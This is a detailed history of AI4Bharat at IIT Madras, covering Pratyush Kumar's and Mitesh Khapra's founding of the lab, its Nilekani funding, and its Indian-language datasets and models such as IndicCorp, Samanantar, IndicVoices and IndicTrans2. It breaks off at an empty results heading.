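# Pratyush Kumar and the founding of AI4Bharat and the Nilekani Centre at IIT Madras

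## The founding of AI4Bharat in 2019 and its turn to Indian languages

AI4Bharat is a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai, that builds open datasets and AI models for Indian languages. "Bharat" is a name for India. Two assistant professors of computer science, Mitesh Khapra and Pratyush Kumar, launched it in July 2019 as a volunteer platform with a much wider purpose than language work. Three years later, a grant from the philanthropists Nandan and Rohini Nilekani turned it into a funded centre. Kumar now runs Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company he co-founded in 2023. A February 2026 profile in Business Today counted the company among the most discussed names in Indian AI.

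### The founders and their teaching company

Kumar came to the project from computer engineering and machine learning rather than language research. His staff biography at IIT Madras lists bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering from IIT Bombay in 2009 and a doctorate in computer engineering from ETH Zurich in January 2014, under Lothar Thiele. He then spent more than two and a half years at IBM Research in Bangalore and a few months consulting for machine-learning start-ups, and joined IIT Madras as an assistant professor in April 2018. IIT Madras' notice *Dr. Pratyush Kumar joined the department faculty* (2018) gives his fields as machine learning and cyber-physical systems, which use computing to sense and control physical equipment.

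Khapra had the background in language. According to the instructor's note on the IIT Madras course page for *Deep Learning Practice*, he earned his doctorate at IIT Bombay and spent four and a half years at IBM Research India, where he worked on subjects including machine translation and learning across languages.

The two men already ran One Fourth Labs, a start-up at the IIT Madras Research Park that sold online courses under the name PadhAI. The name can mean "studies" or "study AI" in Hindi and "path" in Tamil. The first course taught deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and Swarajya reported that it ran for four months with 80 hours of lectures. The company later planned three five-month courses in data science, machine learning and deep learning. Each cost Rs 1,000 (about 15 US dollars in 2019) for students and teachers and Rs 5,000 for working professionals,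 before tax. Learners did their exercises on free cloud services, so they needed only an ordinary computer and a fast connection. The start-up issued the certificates, and IIT Madras gave no credit for the courses.

PadhAI's best students could also be invited to "Summer Garage", a residency at the Research Park where, Swarajya reported, they would work on social problems and on products with commercial value. Kumar linked this teaching to AI4Bharat when the platform launched, saying that India had an acute shortage of AI talent and that One Fourth Labs would work closely with the platform to train people for it. The language group's page, AI4Bharat's *About Us*, lists volunteers from One Fourth Labs as well as from IIT Madras and Microsoft Research, but it does not record whether any of them had been PadhAI students.

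### The launch of 10 July 2019

Khapra and Kumar announced AI4Bharat on 10 July 2019 as a broad AI community rather than a language lab. The fullest account, Careers360's *IIT Madras Faculty launch Platform to accelerate AI Innovation in India* (2019), says it would bring together AI professionals, students, academics, policymakers and experts in other fields to work on agriculture, healthcare, smart cities, sustainability and "Digital India", the government's programme for online public services. Agriculture, healthcare and smart cities were also among the five areas chosen in the 2018 national AI strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think-tank, according to OpenGov Asia's summary.

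Kumar made the case for the platform by arguing that much of AI research was "driven by the problems of the west". For example, he said, building driverless cars took priority over building systems to monitor the condition of rural roads. Domain experts and the government would have to identify the problems particular to India that AI could help with. This argument was about research priorities, not language or a shortage of data, and would have applied equally to a lab working on crops or X-rays.

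Khapra wanted to take AI development "out of silos", and set a first target of 100 selected AI experts and 50 domain experts. He also wanted to work closely with the government, which he called the only way to achieve impact at scale. He thought publicly funded AI research in India focused too much on the problems of tomorrow, and he wanted the platform to solve problems people already had.

OpenGov Asia mentions translation between Indian languages as one example of what the platform might do, alongside a system that would give farmers real-time information about their crops. The press accounts from that week need some caution because they rely on the same official release and repeat the same quotations. The Weekend Leader's *IIT-Madras scientists launch 'AI4Bharat' to boost AI innovation* (2019), a wire story from the agency IANS, adds little to the Careers360 account. These accounts are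 good evidence of what the founders intended in July 2019, but they don't show how many experts signed up.

### Why Indian languages lacked data

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, known as the scheduled languages. They include Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, each with tens of millions of speakers or more, as well as much smaller languages such as Bodo. Language models learn from machine-readable text, and very little was publicly available for most of these languages.

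*AI4Bharat-IndicNLP Corpus* (Kunchukuttan, Kakwani and colleagues, 2020), the lab's first paper on language, surveyed the text available in Indian languages. The Hindi Wikipedia, the largest in any Indian language, held about 40 million words. An early collection for South Asian languages had 92 million words across 14 languages. Common Crawl, a project that copies large parts of the web, yielded around 50 million words of usable sentences for most Indian languages, and more for Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam. The text also needed cleaning, because the same character can have several encodings in Indian scripts and typists are inconsistent.

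Other kinds of data were scarcer still. To train a translation system, engineers normally need a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. To train or test a system that picks out names or answers questions, they need examples that people have labelled by hand. At a tutorial in December 2021, Khapra, Kumar and Kunchukuttan (2021), in *AI4Bharat*, set commonly used English resources against their Hindi counterparts:

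| Resource | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 6 million | 150,000 |
| Sentence pairs in a parallel corpus | 500 million (with French) | 1.5 million (with English) |
| Words in a corpus with names labelled | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 100,000 | 4,600 |

The widest gap, more than 300 to 1, is in translation data. Hindi is the best supplied of the Indian languages, so the comparison understates the gap for the others.

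### From a general platform to a language group

The lab began to focus on Indian languages within weeks of its launch. RepositoryStats, a site that tracks public code, dates its shared catalogue of Indian-language resources to 29 August 2019. On 13 February 2020, according to Inc42's *Google Flags Off Six AI Projects To Improve Lives Of Rural Indians* (2020), Google chose a team from AI4Bharat and IIT Madras, led by Khapra and Kumar, for one of six projects on social problems in Asia. Google's *Applying AI to big problems* explains that the team was to build free typing tools for neglected Indian languages with Storyweaver, a non-profit that publishes openly licensed children's books. The languages were Konkani and Maithili. Google's *Progress from a year of AI for Social Good* later credited the work with making stories easier to read for more than 70,000 children, but Google sponsored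 the project and did not explain how the figure was measured.

The paper by Kunchukuttan and colleagues followed in May 2020 and described a corpus of 2.7 billion words in ten languages, mostly from news websites. By the December 2021 tutorial, the mission statement no longer included the broad programme of 2019. The aim was now to "bring parity with English in AI tech for Indian languages" through open data and open-source code for all 22 scheduled languages. The work covered text, speech, the reading of printed text and sign language. The list of "founding principles" kept only "solve problems today" from the 2019 rhetoric, which is close to Khapra's phrase at the launch.

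The founders' reasons for narrowing the scope are less well documented than the change itself. A summary of a podcast interview with Khapra, Accel's *Building AI4Bharat*, describes how they moved from early experiments in mapping real-world problems to language technology that could support applications in many sectors. On that account, language was still a way of reaching the farmer and the patient, since both need services they can understand. When IIT Madras (2022) announced the Nilekani grant, it left out this change and described AI4Bharat as an initiative set up to build open-source language AI, which does not match the 2019 launch announcement.

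### IndicNLPSuite

In November 2020, Kakwani, Kunchukuttan and colleagues published *IndicNLPSuite*, the set of resources that established the group. It included raw text, a benchmark and trained models, and covered 11 of India's 22 scheduled languages.

The text collection, IndicCorp, holds 8.8 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 453 million sentences. About 1.2 billion of those tokens are in Indian English and about 7.6 billion are in Indian languages. The team found news sites, magazines and blogs through newspaper directories and web searches, and wrote software to copy the pages and extract the articles. The crawl took about six months and drew on more than 1,000 sources, according to the 2021 tutorial. The team then standardized the characters, split the text into sentences and removed duplicates. For copyright reasons, it released the sentences only in shuffled order, so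 that nobody could reassemble the articles.

Kakwani and colleagues reported that IndicCorp was on average nine times as large as OSCAR, the main public collection made from Common Crawl. That figure averages the ratios for the separate languages, including 22 for Punjabi and only two for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. In total, IndicCorp was about four times as large. It was also very uneven, with 1.9 billion tokens for Hindi and 33 million for Assamese. In May the group had hoped to reach a billion words for each major language, but by November only Hindi had passed that mark. IndicCorp did not include Konkani or Maithili, the languages of the Google project.

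The benchmark, IndicGLUE, gave researchers a common test of how well a model understands text. Since labelled data existed for only four or five languages on most tasks, the team generated many of the questions from the structure of web pages. In one task, a model reads a news article and picks its headline from four candidates. In another, it picks the name missing from a Wikipedia passage from four choices. The team could not do this for two reasoning tests, so it paid bilingual speakers three US cents a word to translate English questions into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati.

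IndicBERT, the main model, was kept small so that others could run it cheaply. Google lent the computing power, and training the base version took six days on one of its AI processors. Kakwani and colleagues compared IndicBERT with Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-R, which each covered about 100 languages. On the missing-name task, the base version of IndicBERT averaged 42 per cent, against 39 for mBERT and 28 for XLM-R, where guessing would score 25. It tied with XLM-R on the headline task, but scored 64 to mBERT's 73 on recognizing names of people and places. Some of mBERT's strength may come from its training on Wikipedia, the source of several test sets. The IndicNLPSuite team had deliberately kept Wikipedia out of its own training text.

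The larger IndicBERT did worst on Assamese and Odia, the two languages with the least text, and best on Hindi and Bengali, a result that bears more directly on the argument about data. The text collection, IndicCorp, stayed in use longer than the model. Khapra and colleagues called it "a central resource" in 2021 because the group had used it to train other models and to mine sentence pairs for translation. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) described a successor with 20.9 billion tokens in 24 languages, and by October 2026 *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) offered training text for all 22 scheduled languages.

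IndicNLPSuite has seven authors: Divyanshu Kakwani, Anoop Kunchukuttan, Satish Golla, Gokul N.C., Avik Bhattacharyya, Khapra and Kumar. The same seven had written the May paper, and the group's early web page lists them, by first name, as its only members. A footnote describes the work of Kunchukuttan, who was at Microsoft India, and of Golla as volunteer effort. Kumar's name comes last in both papers, a position computer scientists often give to a senior supervisor.

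### Sign language

Kumar and Khapra also took the lab into sign language, where written text was no help. INCLUDE, a dataset from 2020, consists of short videos that each show one sign of Indian Sign Language. Students at the St. Louis School for the Deaf in Chennai performed the signs, according to the dataset's download page, AI4Bharat's *INCLUDE*. The dataset has about 4,290 videos of 263 signs, with less than four hours of footage from seven signers. AI4Bharat's citation for the INCLUDE paper names Advaith Sridhar, Rohith Gandhi Ganesan, Kumar and Khapra.

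A year later, in *OpenHands*, Selvaraj, NC and colleagues (2021) used the pretraining method that had worked for text to build models that recognize sign language. They used existing software to reduce each video to the positions of 27 points on the signer's upper body, hands and face, which gave the models far less to process than full images. They collected 1,129 hours of unlabelled Indian Sign Language video and pretrained models on it, much as IndicBERT had learned from raw news text. Pretraining improved recognition most when there were few labelled examples, and what the models learned from Indian Sign Language also helped them recognize American, Chinese and Argentinian sign language. The models recognize only single signs, not signed sentences.

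Only Kumar and Khapra are listed on both sign-language papers, which supports the idea that Kumar had a sustained interest in the subject. Khapra is listed last on these two papers and Kumar last on the two about text, but the author lists do not show who led the work or how the two professors divided the supervision.

### Who counts as a founder

The July 2019 announcement names two founders, Khapra and Kumar. Some later pages name three. Hiration, a job-listing site, also lists Kunchukuttan as a co-founder, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a company profile compiled after the Nilekani grant. In 2022, IIT Madras more carefully described a team "led by" the three men over the previous two years.

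That wording fits the other evidence. Kunchukuttan was the first author of the lab's first language paper, and the group processed its text with his open-source Indic NLP Library, whose companion files date from 2014, five years before AI4Bharat existed. He has a strong claim to be a founder of the language work, but Khapra and Kumar were the only founders of the platform itself, which they launched in 2019.

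## How Nilekani funding turned the project into a centre, 2021 to 2022

AI4Bharat built its first language datasets with computing power on loan from Google and the help of volunteers. Nandan and Rohini Nilekani gave it the money to hire on a larger scale, first through EkStep Foundation, a non-profit they had set up to improve schooling, and then through a grant of Rs 36 crore (360 million rupees) in July 2022.

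### The Nilekanis, EkStep and Vivek Raghavan

Nandan Nilekani co-founded the Indian software company Infosys and left it in 2009 to head the Unique Identification Authority of India, the government agency that runs the biometric identity system Aadhaar. Sriram Rajamani, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory in India, said on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast that Aadhaar had enrolled more than 1.3 billion people by 2023. Nilekani's wife, Rohini, had worked on education with non-governmental organizations for about 15 years before the couple started EkStep.

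*From Seed to Forest* (Jha, 2023), a history produced with EkStep's collaboration, traces the foundation to the Nilekanis' 2014 visit to edX, the online-course venture of Harvard and MIT. Nandan Nilekani had just lost an election for Parliament. The couple set aside 10 million US dollars a year for the new project and incorporated EkStep in February 2015, with Shankar Maruwada as co-founder and chief executive. The team abandoned its first product, a learning app, after about 10,000 children had registered. EkStep then built Sunbird, open-source software that the education ministry adopted in 2017 for its national platform, Diksha. AI4Bharat's open datasets and models suited a funder already paying for software that others could use freely.

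Vivek Raghavan, EkStep's chief AI evangelist, connected the foundation to the lab. He holds a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University and volunteered on Aadhaar's biometric systems for nearly 12 years, Business Today reported. He also advised Bhashini, the government's language-technology mission, and was chief mentor of the Nilekani Centre, according to his speaker's biography for Ashoka University's *Building Generative AI for (in) India*. In 2023 he founded Sarvam AI with Kumar.

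### EkStep and the Samanantar project

EkStep and AI4Bharat had been connected for at least a year when the centre opened. *Samanantar* (Ramesh, Doddapaneni et al., 2021) acknowledges an EkStep grant that paid for staff and cloud computing, but does not give the amount. The team was already gathering material in March 2021.

EkStep also took part in the work. Eight of the paper's 18 authors list it as an affiliation: Raghavan and seven people who also list Tarento Technologies, a contractor. The others come from AI4Bharat, IIT Madras and the institute's Robert Bosch Centre for data science and AI, and some list more than one affiliation. Kunchukuttan lists both AI4Bharat and Microsoft.

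Samanantar, a Sanskrit word that the team translates as "semantically similar", is a parallel corpus that links English with 11 Indian languages. The team first collected 12.4 million pairs that others had published, from sources such as software menus, religious texts, film subtitles and the prime minister's speeches. It then mined another 37.4 million from the web, which made the collection four times as large. Hindi had 10.1 million pairs in total, while Assamese had 141,000, of which only 34,000 were new.

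The new pairs came from multilingual news sites, subtitles of educational videos, and government and legislative documents, many of them scanned. IndicCorp, the lab's 2020 collection of raw text, supplied about two-thirds of the corpus. The team got a further 83.4 million pairs by matching sentences in different Indian languages that shared an English translation.

### How the software matched sentences

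A Hindi news article is seldom a direct translation of an English one, but two reports of the same event may contain sentences with the same meaning. To find them, Ramesh and colleagues used LaBSE, an open model from Google that covers 109 languages. LaBSE converts each sentence into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. If *u* is the vector of an English sentence and *v* that of an Indian-language sentence, the score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

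cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. For each Indian-language sentence, the software picked the English sentence with the highest score and kept the pair only if the score passed a cut-off.

For news, the software compared only articles from the same month, and for videos, only subtitles from the same video. The cut-off for these sources was 0.75. But in IndicCorp, the match for a sentence could be any of 100.6 million English sentences, so the team compressed the English vectors, sorted them into 100,000 clusters and searched only the 1,024 clusters nearest to each Indian-language sentence. This allowed about 1,100 searches a second. Compression distorted the scores, so the software recalculated the cosine for the best match from the full vectors and applied a stricter cut-off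 of 0.80. Finally, the team removed duplicates, pairs whose English sentence had fewer than four words, and sentences in the wrong language.

One published example starts with a Tamil sentence that means roughly "They have divided this district into six zones." The software converted it into a vector and compared it with the vectors of the English candidates. The best match was "the province is divided into ten districts", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, above both cut-offs. The English sentence was also long enough, so the software accepted the pair as a translation even though the number is wrong. In another case, the best match for a Tamil sentence meaning "So, what are these containers?" was "So, what are their strengths?" The software rejected that pair, which scored 0.70.

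Such vectors capture the general meaning of a sentence better than its details. For example, a Telugu sentence placing the badminton player Parupalli Kashyap in the quarter-finals of the Korea Open scored 0.88 against an English sentence placing him in the semi-finals.

To find out how common such errors were, the team asked 38 people, all fluent in English and native speakers of the Indian language they were checking, to rate 9,566 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). The pairs that the software had accepted averaged 4.27, and those it had narrowly rejected averaged 2.94. About 80 per cent of the accepted pairs scored 4 or more. The team deliberately sampled as many borderline acceptances as clear ones, so this figure is not an accuracy rate for the whole corpus.

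The cut-off discarded good Odia translations, which were scarce. Pairs just below it averaged 4.33 and pairs just above it averaged 4.34.

### IndicTrans

The team used Samanantar to train IndicTrans, a pair of models, one translating from English into the 11 languages and the other from those languages into English. The team first converted all the Indian-language text into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The languages' scripts descend from Brahmi and their characters largely correspond, so after conversion, words that two languages share could have the same spelling. This helped the models apply what they had learned from Hindi to languages with less data.

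Ramesh and colleagues compared the systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. They also trained a version of IndicTrans on the existing pairs alone, which isolates the effect of the mined data. These are some of the results on FLORES, a test set that other researchers had created:

| Direction | IndicTrans, existing pairs only | IndicTrans, all of Samanantar | Google | Microsoft |
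|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English | 34.3 | 37.9 | 44.2 | 36.9 |
| Kannada to English | 19.5 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| English to Hindi | 32.2 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 31.8 |
| English to Kannada | 9.9 | 18.9 | 32.6 | 22.0 |
| English to Assamese | 7.0 | 6.9 | not tested | 13.6 |

Mining helped most with Kannada, which also had the largest proportional increase in sentence pairs. It did not improve translation into Assamese, for which it had added little text. Google or Microsoft still had the best score for every language on FLORES, in both directions. IndicTrans beat both companies on most of the other test sets, including one where it scored 43.9 from Hindi to English against Microsoft's 38.0. But most of those tests consisted of news, which was also the main kind of text in Samanantar.

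### The inauguration of 28 July 2022

Nandan Nilekani inaugurated the Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat on the IIT Madras campus on 28 July 2022. The Rs 36 crore grant was worth about 4.5 million US dollars, according to MultiLingual's *IIT Madras launches institute for AI and language technology*. A workshop on the same day, which the lab billed as its first on Indian-language AI, introduced students, researchers and start-ups to resources for building Indian-language technology.

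In IIT Madras's announcement, Nilekani linked the centre to Bhashini, whose goal was to give citizens services and information in their own language. He said AI4Bharat would speed up language work "as a public good". Khapra said the centre would focus on closing the gap between English and Indian languages. Raghavan, whom the announcement named as a mentor to the centre, hoped that start-ups and other companies would build on its datasets, tools and models. V. Kamakoti, the institute's director, wanted the research to be put to practical use.

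Kumar placed the centre "at the intersection of academia, industry, and organisations working for the public good". He said this position would let it do research, produce open datasets that could serve as infrastructure, and build applications for the public. His case for the centre was much narrower than the one he had made for AI4Bharat in 2019, when he talked about rural roads and the problems particular to India.

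Kumar was on the IIT Madras faculty from 2018 to 2021, according to NDTV's *Meet Pratyush Kumar, co-brain of Sarvam AI*. By the inauguration, he was a researcher at Microsoft Research and an adjunct at the institute. Microsoft treated the two roles as compatible. On the 2023 podcast, Rajamani called him "one of our researchers" and described AI4Bharat as a partner organization. Kunchukuttan also worked at Microsoft, so Khapra was the only one of the lab's three leaders with a full-time post at IIT Madras.

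### Whose money it was

Published accounts differ on who paid for the centre. In its announcement, IIT Madras attributed the Rs 36 crore to Rohini and Nandan Nilekani, "through Nilekani Philanthropies", the name they use for their giving. The Hindu (2022) and Deccan Herald's *Nilekani Centre for AI4Bharat launched at IIT-M campus* also named Nilekani Philanthropies, but both reports follow the announcement closely, so they add little independent support. On its website at the time of the launch, AI4Bharat called Nandan Nilekani himself the "primary sponsor" and said that EkStep's team collaborated with and mentored the centre.

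Later accounts gave EkStep a larger role. When the press covered a second grant in June 2025, Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat* reported that Nilekani had first backed the lab in 2022 through EkStep. That conflicts with the 2022 announcement and omits EkStep's earlier grant for Samanantar. Business Standard's *Nandan Nilekani commits second multi-year grant to AI4Bharat at IIT Madras* was vaguer, describing the centre as the product of the 2022 grant, "supported by EkStep Foundation". Entrepreneur India's *Nandan Nilekani Increases Support to AI4Bharat* described the 2022 money as Nilekani's own and did not mention his wife.

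The lab's research papers help to explain the confusion. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (December 2022) thanks only Nilekani Philanthropies. *IndicMT Eval*, a study from the same month on how to score translations into Indian languages, acknowledges grants from both EkStep and Nilekani Philanthropies. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023), the successor to IndicTrans, thanks the couple for grants from both in almost the same words.

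Most likely, the Rs 36 crore came from the couple through Nilekani Philanthropies, and EkStep supported the lab separately, with money from 2021 or earlier and with Raghavan's time. The Nilekanis were behind both organizations, so the difference is more about the money's route than its origin. Rohini Nilekani is the person these accounts most often leave out, although IIT Madras named her first.

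### What the other sponsors gave

The launch website listed three sponsors besides Nilekani: the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, Microsoft and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state computing body. Google was not on the list but had also helped. The website and the acknowledgements in the papers from 2022 and 2023 together show what each sponsor provided:

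| Sponsor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nilekani Philanthropies and EkStep | Support for students, research associates and developers; computing; project managers for data collection across India |
| IT ministry, through Bhashini | A grant that paid for translators, reviewers and other language experts |
| Microsoft | Unrestricted research grants, a grant for benchmarks, and its researchers' time |
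| C-DAC | Time on its Param Siddhi supercomputer, and data storage |
| Google | Free use of its AI processors to pretrain language models |

The ministry's grant went to IIT Madras as Bhashini's Data Management Unit, which collects datasets in all 22 scheduled languages. The government therefore paid the people who translated and checked sentences, while the Nilekanis paid for the managers who organized them and for much of the research staff. AI4Bharat did not publish the other sponsors' amounts, so it is hard to judge how much of the budget the Rs 36 crore from its "primary sponsor" covered.

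Kunchukuttan similarly said at the inauguration that AI for so many languages was expensive because of the data and computing power it needed. He thanked "several organisations" rather than the Nilekanis alone.

### Kumar and the grant

No available document shows what part Kumar played in winning the Nilekani grant. IIT Madras did not say who approached the couple or whether the couple initiated contact. Raghavan is one plausible link, since he worked for EkStep and had written the Samanantar paper with Kumar, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, but there is no record of him arranging the grant. Kumar appeared publicly with EkStep's chief executive in the ASU+GSV Summit's fireside chat *AI4Bharat, IIT*, but that was in 2023, after the centre had opened.

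The list of contributions that Gala and colleagues published with IndicTrans2 is the fullest account of who did what in the lab at this time. It has no entry for fundraising. It names Kumar as one of four research leads and credits him, Khapra, Kunchukuttan and Raghavan jointly with conceiving and directing the project.

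## How the centre was organized and what Kumar did in it, 2022 to 2023

The Nilekani Centre had a research group and a much larger data-collection operation. Students, engineers and a few senior researchers built the models. Translators, transcribers and field coordinators across India produced much of the text and speech used to train the models.

### Mission, leaders and staff

The centre kept the lab's aim of parity with English. AI4Bharat's launch website divided the work into four lines: data, models, applications and "ecosystem". The lab would create public datasets, train open models and build sample applications with partners. For the ecosystem, it would offer workshops and teaching material to help researchers, start-ups and the government use the results. When the centre opened, the lab's speech recognition covered nine Indian languages, while its transliteration tools, which convert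 words typed in Roman letters into Indian scripts, covered more than 20.

AI4Bharat's *Planning*, a document for 2022–23, lists bolder goals. The lab wanted to become the "de-facto provider" of technology for translating and transcribing Indian languages, build a speech-to-speech translation engine ready for everyday use, and digitize a million books. The planners wrote "PM Office(?)" beside the engine and "archive.org (?)" beside the books, so they had apparently not settled who would use the engine or supply the books.

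The launch website listed Khapra, Kumar, Kunchukuttan and Raghavan as the team. It called Raghavan chief mentor but did not specify what work each of the other three did at the centre. A later AI4Bharat page about its fieldwork described Khapra as the head of the research group.

Below them, the lab offered remote one-year residencies to recent graduates and remote one-semester internships to students. Translators and transcribers also worked remotely, on long-term contracts or through partner organizations, while software developers came to the office. The staff lists that Gala and colleagues published with IndicTrans2, the lab's 2023 translation model, also include an operations team, with Krishnan Karunganni S as chief of operations and delivery, Ravishankar Venkateswaran as delivery head, and others handling recruitment. Most of the 22 languages had a language lead or a senior project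 manager.

### Bhashini and the Data Management Unit

Much of this workforce existed because of Bhashini, which paid groups of institutions to work on separate technologies. According to LDC-IL, a government-backed consortium for language data, IIT Madras led the speech group. IIIT Hyderabad, IIT Bombay and C-DAC led the translation group, and IIIT Hyderabad also led a group working on reading printed text. The Data Management Unit, also at IIT Madras, was meant to supply all of them with shared data. AI4Bharat ran the unit, and Khapra was its principal investigator, the researcher formally responsible for the project.

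The lab had this role before the Nilekani Centre opened. In May 2022 AI4Bharat published its plan for the unit, *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages*. The plan's survey of translation data found 11.2 million sentence pairs for English and Hindi but none for nine of the 22 scheduled languages: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi. The lab argued for public investment partly because technology companies might have no commercial interest in many languages.

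It estimated that the unit would need more than 250,000 hours of human work, or about 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The targets for each language included:

| Kind of data | Target per language |
|---|---|
| New speech recorded in the field | 300 hours, from 600 speakers |
| Existing audio to transcribe | 700 hours, or 200 for languages with few resources |
| Studio recordings for synthetic voices | 20 hours from a man and 20 from a woman |
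| Photographs of signs, posters and other public text | 10,000 |

The lab planned to employ five junior and two senior language experts for each language, and to get more people from universities, charities and commercial agencies. The planners warned that they might not find anyone able to translate from English into Dogri, but Gala and colleagues later listed six Dogri translators by name.

### Shoonya and Chitralekha

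The lab built its own software, Shoonya, to manage the language work. One worker might collect a sentence, another check it for offensive content, a third translate it and a fourth record it as speech. In the May 2022 plan, AI4Bharat wanted a single tool that kept the links between these versions, so that anyone training a model could trace how each piece of data was produced. The tool would also filter material between tasks, for example by passing only sentences of more than ten words to the translators.

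Gala and colleagues credited 30 people with building Shoonya: 16 interns, 7 lab staff and 7 people from Tarento, the contractor that had also contributed to the Samanantar corpus. AI4Bharat said the first version focused on translation and could show translators a draft from IndicTrans, the lab's 2021 model, to correct. By February 2024, it also handled transcription of audio and scanned text, according to *Shoonya* (Aparna and Sethi 2024).

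Chitralekha applies the lab's models to video. It transcribes speech, translates the transcript into subtitles and can generate a voice-over, although AI4Bharat said the voice-over worked only for videos with one speaker. A person can then correct the text. Both tools are open source, and AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue of AI resources, lists them.

The lab adapted Karya, an open-source app from Microsoft Research, for tasks that people could do on a phone. *Aksharantar* (2022), the paper on the lab's transliteration dataset, describes an early use. The lab took on 68 native speakers from two agencies who had made errors on fewer than 5 per cent of words in trial tasks. Each task on the app contained 100 words, and the lab paid two rupees, or 2.6 US cents, a word.

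### From the Assamese pilot to IndicVoices

Speech was harder to collect because the lab wanted ordinary people talking naturally where they lived. One of its first trials ran from 5 December 2022 to 15 January 2023 in Mirza, a town in the Kamrup district of Assam. AI4Bharat recorded Assamese speakers in a central hotel, five or six at a time in separate rooms, with help from staff of local institutes. In a second round in and around Guwahati in May 2023, coordinators went to many participants' homes so that they would not have to travel through the city's construction works. In June and July the lab trained graduate and postgraduate students to do the same in North Lakhimpur.

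AI4Bharat reported that in one pilot, recording sessions ran much longer than expected and many participants were reluctant to speak freely, so the team had to record their answers again. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab changed its method after such pilots. It added easy opening questions, such as which season a person liked best. In Madurai, nearly everyone asked to describe a tourist attraction chose the same temple, so the team wrote hints that steered people towards less famous places. Strangers paired for a phone conversation exchanged only small talk until the team gave them roles, such as a customer and a shopkeeper haggling over vegetables.

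A local coordinator sat with each participant, explained the purpose, obtained written consent and helped with the recording app. A session took one to four hours and had to produce at least 20 minutes of speech. The lab paid half a day's local wage for each session. Lab staff then listened to every recording. Some people had posed as several participants, and some coordinators had entered false ages or genders to meet the quotas, so the lab began asking participants for a short identification video. Only women on the checking team viewed these videos, and the lab deleted them afterwards.

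About 700 transcribers first wrote down exactly what they heard in the recordings, then senior staff produced a second version in standard spelling. For example, many Hindi speakers pronounce *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, which the first version keeps and the second corrects.

The dataset that Javed and colleagues published in 2024 had 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 languages. The project involved 1,893 workers. Total hours and speakers both exceeded the 2022 targets for field recording, although the amounts varied by language. The plan had set aside a third of the field recordings for unscripted interviews, but 74 per cent of the published speech was spontaneous and another 17 per cent was conversation. Only 1,639 hours had been transcribed.

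Assamese benefited from this. It had the least text of any Indian language in the lab's 2020 collection, but the IndicVoices training set contained more transcribed speech in Assamese (100 hours) than in Hindi (65 hours).

The team used the transcribed speech to train IndicASR, which it described as the first speech recognizer for all 22 languages. On the project's own test recordings, IndicASR made 15 errors per 100 words of Hindi, against about 21 for Google's USM and 34 for OpenAI's Whisper. In Tamil, it made 31 errors per 100 words, against 59 for USM. The test favoured IndicASR, though, because it had trained on recordings from the same project.

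### How the lab spent the grants

Javed and colleagues reported the same division of funding for IndicVoices as Gala and colleagues had for IndicTrans2. The Bhashini grant paid for language workers, now including transcribers, and the Nilekanis' grants paid for research staff, computing and project managers. *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) reports the same division for a project on judging translation quality. The wording is almost identical in all three papers, so they amount to one standard statement by the lab rather than separate accounts of three budgets. None of them gives the sums involved.

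### IndicTrans2

IndicTrans2, the lab's May 2023 translation model, drew on every part of this organization. Gala and colleagues wanted one open model for all 22 scheduled languages, which no company or research group had yet produced. They assembled about 230 million sentence pairs, of which 126 million were new.

Most of the new pairs came from the web. The team mined them for 12 languages with the sentence-matching method it had used for Samanantar. It also applied a stricter filter to existing collections. The filter cut one of these, based on the work of Meta's No Language Left Behind project (NLLB), from 448 million pairs to 85 million. Mining could not help much with languages that had little text online. Hindi had about 39 million pairs, while Dogri had 24,000, all translated by hand.

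The lab's translators therefore mattered most for the smaller languages. They used Shoonya to translate 644,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 140,000 everyday sentences of the kind people use in payment or delivery apps. One worker checked the source sentence, another translated it and a more experienced translator reviewed the result. The team trained the model first on the large collection and last on hand-translated pairs. This final step raised the score for English to Santali from 26.5 to 33.4 out of 100, and the score for English to Hindi from 53.6 to 56.7.

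#### A new test, and a check for copying

The translators also produced a benchmark, IN22, with 2,527 English sentences translated into all 22 languages. Of these, 1,024 come from Wikipedia and other written sources, mostly Indian ones, and 1,503 come from everyday conversations that the team wrote for the benchmark.

A benchmark is unfair if its "human" translations are really edited machine output, because the system that supplied the draft will score too well. The team switched off machine suggestions in Shoonya and then looked for signs of copying. It translated the same sentences with Google, Microsoft, NLLB and the first IndicTrans, and used BLEU scores to measure how closely each result matched the translator's version. If *T* is the translator's version and *Sᵢ* and *Sⱼ* are the outputs of any two systems, the team accepted the work only when

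|BLEU(*Sᵢ*, *T*) − BLEU(*Sⱼ*, *T*)| ≤ 10

Suppose a translation scored 30 against Microsoft's output, 32 against NLLB's and 55 against Google's. The 25-point gap would suggest that the translator had started from Google's output, and the team would give the sentences to someone else. The test relies on differences between the machine systems, so it would miss a translator who copied a sentence that all the systems translated the same way.

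#### Results in 2023

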